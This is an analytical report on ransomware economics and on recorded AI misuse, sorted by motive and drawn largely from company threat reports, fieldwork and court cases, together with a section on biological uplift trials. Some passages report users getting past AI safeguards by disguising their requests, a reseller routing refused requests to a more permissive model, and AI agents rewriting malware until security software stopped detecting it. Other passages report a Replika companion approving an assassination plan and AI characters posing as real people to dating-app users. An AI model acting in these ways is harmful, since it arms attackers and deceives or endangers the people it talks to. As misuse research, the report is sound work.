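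*A Tale of Two Markets* (2022) reports that affiliates base the ransom on the size of the victim company and may use its financial documents to justify the amount. Those who worked with the gang DarkSide preferred large corporations. The gang Akira instead seeks many victims. It demands less but gets paid more often than average, according to *Insider threats loom while ransom payment rates plummet* (2025) by Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to extortion.

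In *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions, counted 376 incidents worth about $121 million for the ransomware gang Akira and 353 worth about $395 million for another gang, ALPHV. That averages roughly $320,000 per incident for Akira and $1.1 million for ALPHV.

A shortage of skilled labour has limited how many victims a gang can attack. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) argues that there are far more vulnerable companies than people able to break into them. It cites research which found that turning a software flaw into a working attack took about three weeks on average. People who can do this can often earn a comfortable living legally as programmers, so gangs find it easier to recruit in countries without much of a software industry.

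The gang CL0P spreads its costs over many victims. It buys a flaw in software that many organisations use to store or transfer files, steals data from as many of them as it can, and demands money from each. The flaw it used in 2021 reportedly cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that CL0P probably made tens of millions of dollars from it, but that later campaigns earned much less.

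| Year | Software | Organisations affected | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Accellion | Over 100 | Close to 25% |
| 2023 | GoAnywhere | 100–150 | Close to 20% |
| 2023 | MOVEit | 2,000–3,000 | About 2.5% |
| 2024 | Cleo | Several hundred | None recorded |

These rates are rough because they come from Coveware's own cases. They imply that 50 to 75 MOVEit victims paid, about twice as many as in 2021, although the share that paid had fallen by 90%. For a while, CL0P could make up for the lower payment rate by attacking more organizations, but by 2025 this no longer worked. A campaign that year exposed sensitive data, and victims couldn't easily tell what they had lost, yet it was among the least successful so far at getting victims to pay.

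Coveware thinks victims have learned how little they gain by paying. Payment doesn't remove the legal duty to report a breach, and the criminals may keep the data anyway. In 2024 police discovered that the gang LockBit had kept data from victims who had paid, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). Anyone who tried to extort a government with a pathogen would face the same distrust, and probably couldn't point to earlier victims for whom paying had worked.

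### How much victims pay

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, publishes the best-known yearly totals. FinCEN's totals come from financial institutions that report under American law.

| Year | Chainalysis | FinCEN |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $983 million | |
| 2022 | $567 million | |
| 2023 | $1.1 billion, later $1.25 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 2024 | $813.55 million, later $892 million | $734 million |
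| 2025 | $820 million so far | |

ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023* reports the earliest Chainalysis figures. The first estimate for 2024, in SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Payments Dropped to $813 Million in 2024*, was 35% below the 2023 total. *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (Chainalysis, 2026) includes payments traced since then, and the fall now looks more like 29%. Chainalysis expects the 2025 total to approach or exceed $900 million as it traces more payments, in which case payments may not have fallen that year.

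There is no full-year total for 2026 yet, but Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counted 6,256 victims in the first half of the year, 45% more than in the same period of 2025. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that the median payment among its clients was $400,000 in the third quarter and the average just over $1 million. In the second quarter, the median was only $150,000, but a few very large payments, many of them from law firms, raised the average to nearly $1.9 million, so a single quarter's average is not very informative.

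Estimates of the share of victims who pay differ even more. Chainalysis puts it at 28% for 2025. Its earlier estimates were 79% for 2022 and 64% for 2024, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. In the second quarter of 2026, 15% of Coveware's clients paid when criminals had stolen data without encrypting it. But Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) found that 48% of victims with encrypted data paid. The security company Proofpoint found that 54% of victims worldwide paid, according to SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026).

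Some of the gap arises because the figures count different victims. Victims whose files are locked need something back from the criminals, so they are more likely to pay. Coveware's clients have professional advisers, who can tell them how often criminals break their promises. The Chainalysis rate seems to depend partly on the victims that gangs name on their websites, and in 2025 several gangs reposted old victims or copied names from other gangs. False listings like these lower the recorded share of victims who pay, even though nobody has refused to pay.

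Many payments also go unrecorded. Victims may pay to keep an attack secret, and Marrinan (2026), in *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity*, explains that tracing companies count only what they can prove with over 99% accuracy. FinCEN's totals omit payments that banks don't notice or report, but they also include attempted payments, which raises them. FinCEN's median payment for 2024 is about $155,000, while the Chainalysis median is under $13,000, perhaps because banks are more likely to notice large payments.

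Most of the other figures come from companies with something to sell. Sophos sells protection, so it gains if ransomware looks frightening. Coveware belongs to Veeam, which sells backup software and gains if customers think restoring their systems is better than paying. These interests don't make the figures wrong, and they wouldn't all bias them in the same direction. Recorded payments of very roughly a billion dollars a year seem believable, but small changes from one year to the next don't mean much.

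### What changes when attacks get cheaper

Leaving punishment aside, an attack is worth making if the ransom times the chance of payment is more than the cost. So

**Break-even ransom = cost of the attack ÷ chance of payment**

Suppose an attack costs $10,000 in skilled labour and has a 5% chance of ending in payment. To profit on average, the attacker has to demand more than $200,000, which most small businesses could not pay. If AI reduces the cost to $100, the ransom only has to be above $2,000, and a small business such as a dental practice becomes worth attacking.

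An affiliate who gives the operator 22.5% needs more, about $258,000 in the first case and $2,600 in the second. If small victims pay only 1% of the time, even the $100 attack needs a ransom above $10,000.

If AI removed the limit on labour, attackers could add small organisations to their targets without abandoning large ones. An attacker with time for only ten attacks a year picks the ten most profitable targets, but without that limit has reason to attack every target that would yield a profit. The model in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* gives a similar result for ransomware, with more attackers targeting small firms and little change for large ones.

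Published figures for the cost of using AI in cyberattacks are very low. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites a March 2026 report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in which a full AI attempt at a simulated attack on a company cost about £65. No public model finished the exercise at the time, but by July stronger models were completing a simulated attack on a corporate network. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of one run of its laboratory prototype at about $0.70.

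A real crime costs more than that. The prototype starts on an already infected computer and doesn't negotiate or collect the ransom. Many attackers also have to buy access. The crime-prevention company Darkweb IQ told Chainalysis that the average price of access fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, partly because of AI-assisted tools. With a 5% chance of payment, an attacker would need a ransom of almost $8,800 to recover the $439 on average. The cheapest access is often of limited use, and control of a whole company network still sells for much more.

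Even so, the direction is clear, and Murphy and Stone expect it to hurt what they call trailing-edge organisations, which run old software, have too few security staff and are slow to install updates. In a British government survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. This neglect was a fairly sensible gamble while attackers had more profitable things to do. These organisations tend to spend more on security only after an attack, which will be too late for many. They also have too little reason to spend, because customers bear part of the loss when customer data leak.

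*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that a criminal who can try thousands of systems at almost no extra cost can fail on nearly all of them and still make a profit.

AI can also help defenders. If a software supplier uses it to find and fix flaws, a small company may benefit without hiring anyone. But the company still has to install the fixes, and trailing-edge organisations are bad at that.

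The evidence is mixed on whether gangs have already moved to smaller victims. Corsin Camichel, whose company eCrime.ch tracks the victims that gangs claim, told Chainalysis that gangs have made this move because they assume small companies pay faster. But the median payment more than quadrupled in 2025. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* attributes the increase to gangs focusing on larger victims. Gangs may be attacking more small companies but still collecting mostly from bigger ones.

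### Colonial Pipeline and the fear of governments

In May 2021 a DarkSide affiliate infected the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, and it stayed shut for five days. Petrol stations across the south-east ran out of fuel as drivers rushed to fill up. Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. DarkSide then announced that it was only after money, had not meant to cause trouble for society, and would check its affiliates' targets in future.

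The attack hurt the ransomware business. The US Justice Department seized most of the bitcoin paid as ransom within about a month, and President Biden raised ransomware with Vladimir Putin. DarkSide said it had lost control of its servers and was shutting down. Several large Russian-language crime forums banned advertisements for ransomware because the attention endangered their other trade. This fits the argument that people who want money have reason to avoid harm that brings armies and intelligence services after them.

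The lesson didn't last. That summer a gang called BlackMatter appeared, and American officials thought it might be DarkSide under a new name. It promised to leave critical infrastructure alone, but in September it attacked farm cooperatives in the Midwest. The FBI later linked many of the developers and money launderers of another gang, ALPHV, to DarkSide and BlackMatter. In February 2024 an ALPHV affiliate attacked Change Healthcare, which handles medical claims for much of the United States, and for weeks pharmacies and clinics had trouble getting paid. The ransom was $22 million, five times what Colonial had paid.

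Murphy and Stone doubt that fear of governments will restrain attackers once attacks are cheap. Attackers can't predict how much damage they will do, as DarkSide found out, and a much larger number of criminals would find it harder to agree to leave certain targets alone. But I think a gang can fear the FBI without such an agreement.

 But the fear lasts only while investigators can identify attackers, and AI may remove the reused code and working habits that give them away.

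### Costa Rica and attacks that add up

Several smaller attacks can together cause a national emergency. In April 2022 the Conti gang broke into Costa Rica's finance ministry and then into other public bodies, 27 in all by the new president's count. It demanded $10 million and later $20 million, but the government refused to pay. The tax and customs systems were down for weeks, and goods piled up at the border while officials worked on paper. Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency on 8 May, the day he became president. At the end of the month another gang, Hive, attacked the public health service, and thousands of patients missed appointments.

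Each of these was a fairly ordinary ransomware attack. Together they did national harm because they came within weeks of each other in a country of five million people, where public offices depend on one another and only a limited number of experts can repair their systems. If attacks become easy to carry out, many gangs could produce the same result without planning it or even knowing about each other.

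Costa Rica is an imperfect example of this, because one gang, Conti, did most of the damage and may not have been interested only in money. Conti urged Costa Ricans to overthrow their government. The gang was already falling apart after a leak of its internal messages, and some researchers concluded that it wanted publicity more than the ransom.

The damage can also be far larger than what the criminals collect. Chainalysis cites an estimate that the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost £1.9 billion, or about $2.5 billion. That is three times the ransoms it traced worldwide that year. Profit-seekers seem more likely to cause a catastrophe through careless damage like this than through a deliberate plan to kill people.

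### NotPetya and false extortion

In June 2017 the computer worm NotPetya locked machines across Ukraine and displayed a demand for $300 in bitcoin on each. Its makers could not restore the files of people who paid, although it looked like ransomware. It spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk and the drugmaker Merck. The American and British governments blamed Russian military intelligence, but Russia denied responsibility. The White House estimated the damage at over $10 billion.

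Victims would soon stop paying a ransomware gang that never restored any files. A state that wants to hurt an enemy doesn't need victims to pay, and it can use a ransom note to make the attack look like somebody else's crime. The note is therefore weaker evidence of motive than whether the attacker has a working way to collect money and restore files.

WannaCry, which spread a month before NotPetya, is harder to classify. Investigators blamed North Korea, which steals to raise money. Murphy and Stone put the losses at more than $4 billion and the ransoms at only about $250,000, or about $16,000 of damage for every dollar collected. The attack may have been a state's incompetent attempt at extortion. Counting NotPetya and WannaCry as ordinary ransomware overstates how much destruction profit-seekers choose to cause.

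### The market in attack tools

Both worms used EternalBlue, a method of attacking Windows that hackers had obtained from the US National Security Agency and published. Attack tools can easily reach people whose aims are very different from the original owner's, and some people sell them as a business.

The trade in access to hacked networks is small. Chainalysis traced about $14 million to access brokers in 2025, while ransomware gangs received about 58 times as much. Chainalysis says this suggests a substantial return on investment for the gangs, but they also have to pay for labour, software and money laundering, and some of the brokers' customers aren't ransomware gangs. Ransom payments tend to rise within about 30 days of a jump in brokers' income, so the police might be able to use such a jump as a warning.

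Government hackers already buy from some of the same suppliers as criminals. Chainalysis reports that groups linked to Iran, Russia and China use commercial hosting and services that disguise where internet traffic comes from. Some of these suppliers will serve anyone who pays, although a few claim to ban child abuse material.

Spyware companies sell more openly. The Israeli company NSO Group makes Pegasus, which can take over a phone, and says it licenses it only to governments for fighting crime and terrorism. Researchers have found Pegasus on the phones of journalists, activists and politicians, and in 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO on a trade blacklist.

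A seller that vets its customers can still lose control of its methods. In August 2024 Google reported that hackers it linked to the Russian government had used attack code identical or strikingly similar to code from NSO and another spyware company, Intellexa. Google did not know how the hackers got it.

Terrorists could also try to buy from these markets, but there is little public evidence that any group has bought the means for a highly destructive cyberattack. A $439 login to a company's network provides far less than an attacker would need to shut down a power grid. Some sellers might turn terrorists away for fear of the kind of attention that ended DarkSide, but an access broker on a crime forum seldom knows who the buyer is. Sales by government-licensed spyware companies are much easier to regulate because those companies know who their buyers are.

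## What has been seen of AI misuse, by motive

Companies that run AI models can see part of what people try to do with them, and several now publish what they find. The most detailed recent account is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The users included suspected government hackers, criminals, spyware vendors, state propaganda offices and people with a political cause. Anthropic chose the cases because they were new or striking, so readers can't infer from them how common each kind of misuse is.

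Anthropic argues that skill no longer distinguishes these groups, and that state and criminal attackers now differ mainly in motive. Investigators used to be able to guess from the quality of an attack whether a government was behind it. But in November 2025 Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored group that had used AI to carry out attacks largely without human help, and within a year it found criminals and a lone activist working in much the same way.

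### Criminals and companies that want money

The criminals mostly stole data and threatened to publish it. Anthropic banned several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for this kind of extortion. The suspected affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from one technology company, including millions of payment card records, and accessed tens of millions of passenger records at an airline. One affiliate broke into a software supplier and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

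In the case of an energy company, the hackers claimed they could control the electric car chargers in customers' homes. Among the extortion cases, this comes closest to an attack on infrastructure. Anthropic doesn't report that the hackers did so, and as extortionists they had little reason to.

One attacker also claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had broken into and extorted. The bounties seem to have added to the attacker's income from crime rather than replaced it.

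Another group, which spoke Russian, stole data from a victim and tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. It then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. It wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but more than a dozen attempts to get it failed. Criminals evidently think a better model is worth a lot of effort, which is some evidence that restricting the best models hinders them.

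Fraud can reach many more people than extortion, though each loses less. A Chinese app studio built over 20 dating apps and filled them with AI characters that it passed off as real people. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 of the characters talked to at least 25,000 people, who had to pay to keep the conversation going. The studio also hired real people for video calls, which Claude could not do. A few users told the characters they were seriously ill or in great distress, and the characters carried on as before.

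Propaganda is also for sale. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news websites to a French advertising agency that seemed to promote whatever politics its clients paid for. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. AI had made the articles cheap to write, but most of those that Anthropic identified attracted hardly any readers. The propaganda that reached real audiences mostly went out through state broadcasters, which already had listeners.

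None of this was a catastrophe, and it largely fits the argument that people who want money avoid harm they can't control. Amateurs are less reassuring, because someone who doesn't understand his own program could easily cause more harm than he intends. In 2024 a Tokyo court convicted Ryuki Hayashi, who had little background in computing, of creating malicious software with the help of chatbots. He told police he had hoped to make money from ransomware. His program did no known damage.

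### Governments and their contractors

Governments appear in far more of Anthropic's cases than criminals do. Hackers that Anthropic links to Russian intelligence targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and stole designs for military drones. When security software began to detect their malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until the software no longer detected it. Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, highlights an Iran-linked operation that used Claude to help target American naval forces.

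Many of the other state cases involve a government's wish to control its own people, a motive distinct from terror, prestige, profit and military advantage. A consultant who probably worked with Mali's intelligence service used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards across all three of the country's mobile networks. He had Claude remove the warrant requirement from the part that writes files on individuals. Chinese and Iranian users compiled reports on dissidents, religious leaders and exiles. Such surveillance can gravely harm a whole country without killing large numbers of people, so whether it counts as catastrophic misuse depends on how broadly we interpret "damage".

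The consultant himself was presumably working for a fee. So, presumably, was a company that was building a system to sort social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location and political loyalty. Anthropic says the company was probably S2T, an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance firm.

Six cases involved conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. One Chinese user, whom Anthropic links to military research institutes, built software for planning attacks on air defences and changed its example targets to sites in Taiwan partway through. A small team of Russian freelancers worked on a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, without human approval. The freelancers claimed that the Russian defence ministry funded them, but Anthropic could not confirm this. They used most of their accounts only for ordinary civilian work.

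### The rocket test in Yemen

The Yemeni case went furthest towards a working weapon. A group in northern Yemen was developing a guided rocket, a ballistic missile and a family of longer-term missile designs. It wanted the ballistic missile to fly more than 2,000 km, roughly the distance to Tel Aviv. Anthropic does not name the group. The Houthi movement, which has fired missiles at Israel, controls most of northern Yemen, but location alone doesn't prove the group belonged to it.

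The group used Claude in place of software engineers. It ran several copies at once and gave each a task, such as writing code, doing research or checking another copy's code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many requests, but the group got others through by disguising their purpose.

The group then fired a guided rocket, and the test seems to have failed. Within hours, it returned to ask Claude why. Anthropic found no evidence that the group ever had a working weapon. It banned the group's accounts, but by then the group had built simulation software that runs without Claude.

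An outsider who sees only the chats can't measure how much Claude helped this group. AI didn't make the rocket work, and the group, like the others in the weapons cases, already had the hardware and knew how to handle it. But most rockets fail early tests, and a programme's success usually depends on how quickly its engineers can find the fault and try again. If Claude shortened that step from weeks to hours, it may have helped a good deal even though the test failed.

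### The biological cases

Anthropic also published five cases of biological research, three on viruses and two on toxins. It says that, as far as it knows, no company had published such cases before. All five users were working scientists in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer its service, and several had links to state or military institutions. Their work could help people make medicines and vaccines, but also weapons.

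Anthropic writes of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm," and it withheld their names for that reason. It also says the cases are not evidence that a biological threat is imminent. News coverage made the cases sound more definite. *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* (Vicens and Baptista, 2026) reports that Anthropic broke up attempts to develop biological weapons with Claude.

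Anthropic's suspicions rest largely on context. In one case the planned work would have taken place at a military research institute, and in another the scientist asked Claude to keep the description of certain toxins vague in progress reports. The vagueness could have been meant to hide a weapons programme or to protect unpublished results. Anthropic points out that thousands of people worked for Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, most of whom thought their research was basic or defensive. A scientist's motive may therefore reveal nothing about the aims of the people who fund the work.

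The safeguards blocked the most worrying requests in the first case. In the second, they confined the scientist to Anthropic's weakest models, which mainly gave clerical help. They did little to hinder the toxin research, because Anthropic had designed its filters to keep novices from acquiring known weapons, and this was original work by experts.

In the first case, the scientists were customers of a business that resold access to AI models. When Claude's refusals annoyed them, the business arranged for a competitor's more permissive model to answer instead. Anthropic banned the business's accounts in May 2026, but it returned within days. The people who organised this displacement seem to have wanted only to satisfy their customers.

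Anthropic later examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in countries it regards as adversaries and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The five published cases give a more alarming picture because Anthropic chose them for being troubling.

### What other companies report

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft describe a similar range of users, but until recently they were more doubtful that AI gave attackers anything new. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and that they were mainly using AI to do familiar things faster. Google reached a similar conclusion about government hackers in January 2025. By that November it had found malicious programs that query an AI model while they run, including one that Russian military hackers had used in Ukraine.

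The companies sometimes see different parts of one operation. In July 2026, Microsoft described how the Russian hackers attacked hotel guests through the Wi-Fi, two months before Anthropic published its account. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a Kenyan user who was producing fake grassroots support for politicians. OpenAI had apparently acted against related accounts before then. Such overlaps make it more likely that the companies have understood these cases correctly. They also show that people who lose an account with one company try another.

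Microsoft's 2025 security report found that at least 52% of attacks with a known motive were for money, while only 4% were purely for espionage. These figures cover all cyberattacks, with or without AI, but they suggest that Anthropic's published cases greatly overstate governments' share of AI misuse.

### Boko Haram

Terrorist groups hardly appear in these company reports, so the best evidence about them comes from fieldwork. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge University, interviewed former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist movement whose two main factions include the Islamic State's West African branch. She held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 people in the north-east of the country (HSToday, *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*) in the summer of 2025 and early 2026 (Juelich (2026), *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*).

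Few researchers could have done these interviews. Juelich had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, and she says in *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that it still took a lot of trust-building to get people to talk. ADF Magazine, which covers African security, describes the interviewees as mid-level commanders and technical specialists who were last involved in 2024.

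They told her that both factions used chatbots to plan attacks, troubleshoot weapons, stay hidden and review afterwards what had gone wrong. They named ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and the Chinese model DeepSeek. According to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*, Islamic State began training the factions in about 2023, and they set up AI teams of 5 to 20 people. Chow (2026), in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*, adds that foreign trainers brought laptops with software to hide users' locations and messages.

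A group with trainers, a budget and a team for AI has done more than try it out, which matters for the argument that terrorists are slow to take up new technology. Kempkey and colleagues worry about knowledge spreading from war zones in this way, because wars produce radicals with practical experience who can teach others.

The fighters had a practical reason for using AI. "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," one of them says in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). Bomb makers can die from a mistake before they learn from it, so advice that prevents a few accidents is very useful to them even if it contains nothing secret.

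AI did not always give them accurate advice. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that one faction used AI to work out how fighters could jump trenches on motorcycles, as they had seen in a film. Eighteen fighters died in training, and eight made the jump. A normal army would have stopped after far fewer deaths. A group that values its members' lives so little can keep acting on bad advice until some of it works.

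Some interviewees also said the group had once considered mass-casualty weapons. Juelich stresses that the group's use of AI has remained conventional, but treats the interviewees' enthusiasm as a warning. The group's restraint fits what we would expect of people who need recruits and supplies from the local population, though the interviews can't show whether this was the reason.

The former fighters she interviewed may misremember, or exaggerate how advanced their group was. She spoke to most of them more than once, which will have helped her spot inconsistencies. But we can't tell from the interviews whether the attacks killed more people than they would have without AI. And if most of these people left in or before 2024, they were describing models much weaker than today's.

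### Lone attackers

Lone attackers' use of AI comes to light when police search their phones and prosecutors read their chats out in court. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, an October 2026 review by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague, identifies at least eleven extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. It examines twelve violent plots in which chatbots gave support. In August 2026, police in Montreal arrested a teenager who they allege was planning to attack a school for ideological reasons and may have used AI to prepare.

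In its own database of such plots, Small Wars Journal (2025) finds that people used AI to learn about weapons and secrecy, picture the attack they had in mind and refine their plans in conversation. DW, the German broadcaster, describes this as a change from the previous three or four years, when extremists mainly used AI for propaganda.

On New Year's Day 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, an American soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla truck as it blew up outside a Las Vegas hotel. Seven people had minor injuries. Police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, but as a member of the special forces he probably knew a good deal about them already.

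In May 2025 Guy Bartkus, who believed that people should not have children, bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him and injured four others. Federal investigators said he had used an AI chatbot to look up explosives. The man they accused of supplying him with chemicals died in custody before trial, so no court tested the claim about the chatbot.

A chatbot encouraged Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, meaning to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion on the app Replika, which replied approvingly when he told it he was an assassin. A British court sentenced him to nine years in 2023. He wanted revenge for a colonial massacre in India and was also mentally ill, so he might have made the attempt without the app. But if chatbots do encourage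 such people, they raise the rate of attempted attacks, and tests of a model's knowledge of weapons would not measure this effect.

AI may also create new grievances that motivate violence. ICCT mentions research on whether job losses and isolation could contribute to political violence, possibly against data centres and the heads of AI companies.

### Where the motives led

The table sorts the cases by what the users seem to have wanted. I added a row for political control because so many of the state cases belong there.

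| Motive | Who | Observed pathway | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terror | Boko Haram; lone attackers | Guns, bombs and other ordinary attacks | Deaths and injuries, with AI's share unknown |
| Political cause without violence | A French-speaking activist | Theft and exposure of opponents' personal data | Access to at least 14 organisations |
| Prestige | No clear case | None clear | Unknown |
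| Profit | Extortionists; fraudsters; sellers of propaganda and spyware | Data theft, fraud and paid services | Large thefts, but no national emergency |
| Military advantage | Users in Yemen, Russia, China and Iran | Conventional weapons and espionage | One failed rocket test; stolen drone designs |
| Political control | State bodies and contractors in Mali, China and Iran | Surveillance and propaganda | At least one national system in use |
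| Unclear | Scientists in the five biological cases | Research with both medical and military uses | No known weapon |

AI misuse for a political cause is not necessarily terrorism, as the case of one French-speaking activist suggests. Working alone, the activist used Claude to attack European parties, media and think tanks, then built a search engine from tens of millions of stolen records that let anyone look up supporters of a political movement by name. Nobody died, but a violent person could use such a tool to find victims, whatever its maker intended.

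The gap for prestige probably reflects the limits of the records more than the rarity of the motive. A company can see that a user is stealing data, but it can't tell that the user wants to impress friends unless the user says so. Two of the people behind a Chinese hacking campaign were undergraduates, and one was applying for a job in offensive security. Anthropic classes the campaign as espionage, but the students may have been at least partly trying to build a reputation.

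Nobody in these cases clearly tried to use AI to kill thousands of people. The lone attackers wanted to kill, but mostly chose weapons that could kill only a few. Boko Haram had considered worse attacks, but used AI for the war it was already fighting. The scientists had the most dangerous skills, but nobody has shown that they meant any harm. The missile work in Yemen came closest to a deliberate attempt at large-scale destruction, and it looks like an ordinary weapons programme with a small staff.

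### Gradual gains or early signs of worse

Some researchers think roughly this pattern will continue. Subrahmanian, writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), expects gradual gains, with groups relying on the same commercial and open-source tools as everyone else. Broekaert and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute, draw on the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin, who finds that extremists adopt technologies that are cheap, simple, portable and easy to hide. For example, the man who drove a truck into a New Orleans crowd in 2025 had scouted the area with smart glasses. A chatbot meets all of Cronin's conditions and a laboratory meets none.

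Juelich is more alarmed by much the same evidence. Boko Haram was already using AI for much more than propaganda while many analysts still thought jihadists used it for little else. If outsiders took years to notice ordinary uses, they could also be slow to notice an extraordinary one. Anthropic likewise expects more and more kinds of attackers to run largely automated operations, after seeing the practice spread from a suspected state group to individuals in under a year.

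The gradual view fits the recorded cases better, since nearly everyone used AI to do more of what they were already doing, or to do it with fewer people. But the disagreement is mostly about what happens next, and past cases are weak evidence of that because the models keep changing. Apart from one case of copying, nobody in Anthropic's report had used its strongest models. Small gains can also add up to a large one if they remove someone's last obstacle. The Yemeni group was short of software engineers, and a group that lacked only a competent microbiologist would look just as unremarkable until it succeeded.

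A good test is whether anyone uses AI to attempt a kind of attack they couldn't have carried out before. Hayashi's ransomware and the activist's search engine, which Anthropic says one person built alone, probably both qualify. No such case is publicly known for weapons of mass destruction.

### What the records miss

In a separate study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It had found them with automated filters and its own investigators, which catch careless users more easily. Anthropic also thinks people who openly state a harmful aim are usually not very sophisticated. Its reports may therefore underrepresent the people we should worry about most.

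A company can also notice a worrying user without preventing an attack. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 over violent content, but decided the case did not meet its threshold for telling the police.

Companies have to guess at motives from the chats, and they seldom learn what happened next. Anthropic could not establish who was paying the French agency, and it has only low confidence that one Chinese user who tried to recruit informants in Syria was a contractor for state security. Anthropic also has its own interests. It competes with the Chinese AI companies it accuses of copying its models, and it already sells the kind of access, for vetted users only, that it proposes as a remedy for biological misuse. Outsiders can't check most of its findings, because it can't publish its users'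 conversations.

Court records, by contrast, contain detailed evidence, but mostly about people who attacked or came close to it. They can also make AI look more important than it is. Most attackers in 2015 had used a search engine, but people didn't blame search engines for the attacks. As more people use chatbots, more attackers will have used one, even if it made no difference to what they did.

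The largest gap is open-weight models. Mali's surveillance system runs on local models, so banning the consultant did not affect the finished system. The Chinese user who planned attacks on air defences also ran a private model alongside Claude. Anthropic knows about these cases only because both people also used Claude. Someone who used only a downloaded model would not appear in any company's report.

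A hypothetical example shows how much this could distort the reported figures. Suppose 1,000 extortionists and 100 would-be terrorists misuse AI. The extortionists all use hosted models because they want the best ones, while 90 of the terrorists use downloaded models to avoid attention. If companies catch a fifth of the people misusing their own services, they will report 200 extortionists and 2 terrorists. Terrorists would then be about 1% of the reported misusers, although they are about 9% of the total.

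The real proportions could differ from the observed ones in either direction. Boko Haram's members had strong reasons to avoid American companies, yet they used ChatGPT and Claude, probably because these were good and easy to get. But fear of being caught should push careful people towards downloaded models, and that pressure will grow as those models improve and companies get better at detecting misuse.

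## Experiments and forecasts: how much AI adds, and for whom

Records of misuse can't show what the same people would have managed without AI. An experiment can, because the researchers decide who gets it.

### How an uplift trial works

In an uplift trial, volunteers do tasks that stand in for part of an attack, such as writing a plan or carrying out harmless laboratory work. Researchers randomly assign them to a group with AI or one with only the internet. Graders then score the work, ideally without knowing which group it came from.

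The random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI differ from people who don't. If the volunteers could pick their own group, the most determined might all pick AI, and we would mistake the effect of their determination for the effect of the model.

We can measure uplift as a ratio or a difference, and the two can give very different impressions. If AI raises the share of people who succeed from 1% to 3%, the success rate triples, but 97 people in 100 still fail. If it raises the share from 50% to 75%, the ratio is only 1.5, but 25 more people in 100 succeed. The ratio is the measure that matters for expected harm, because we calculate expected harm by multiplying the success rate by other factors.

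### Trials on biological tasks

Anthropic found a large effect in a small trial before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those with the new model scored 63%. Anthropic decided it could not rule out a serious danger and released the model with stronger safeguards. The scores don't measure the chance of success, however, because a single fatal mistake would make even a high-scoring plan fail.

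A much larger trial in a real laboratory found that AI helped far less. The research group Active Site published it in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks like those virologists do. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the central sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

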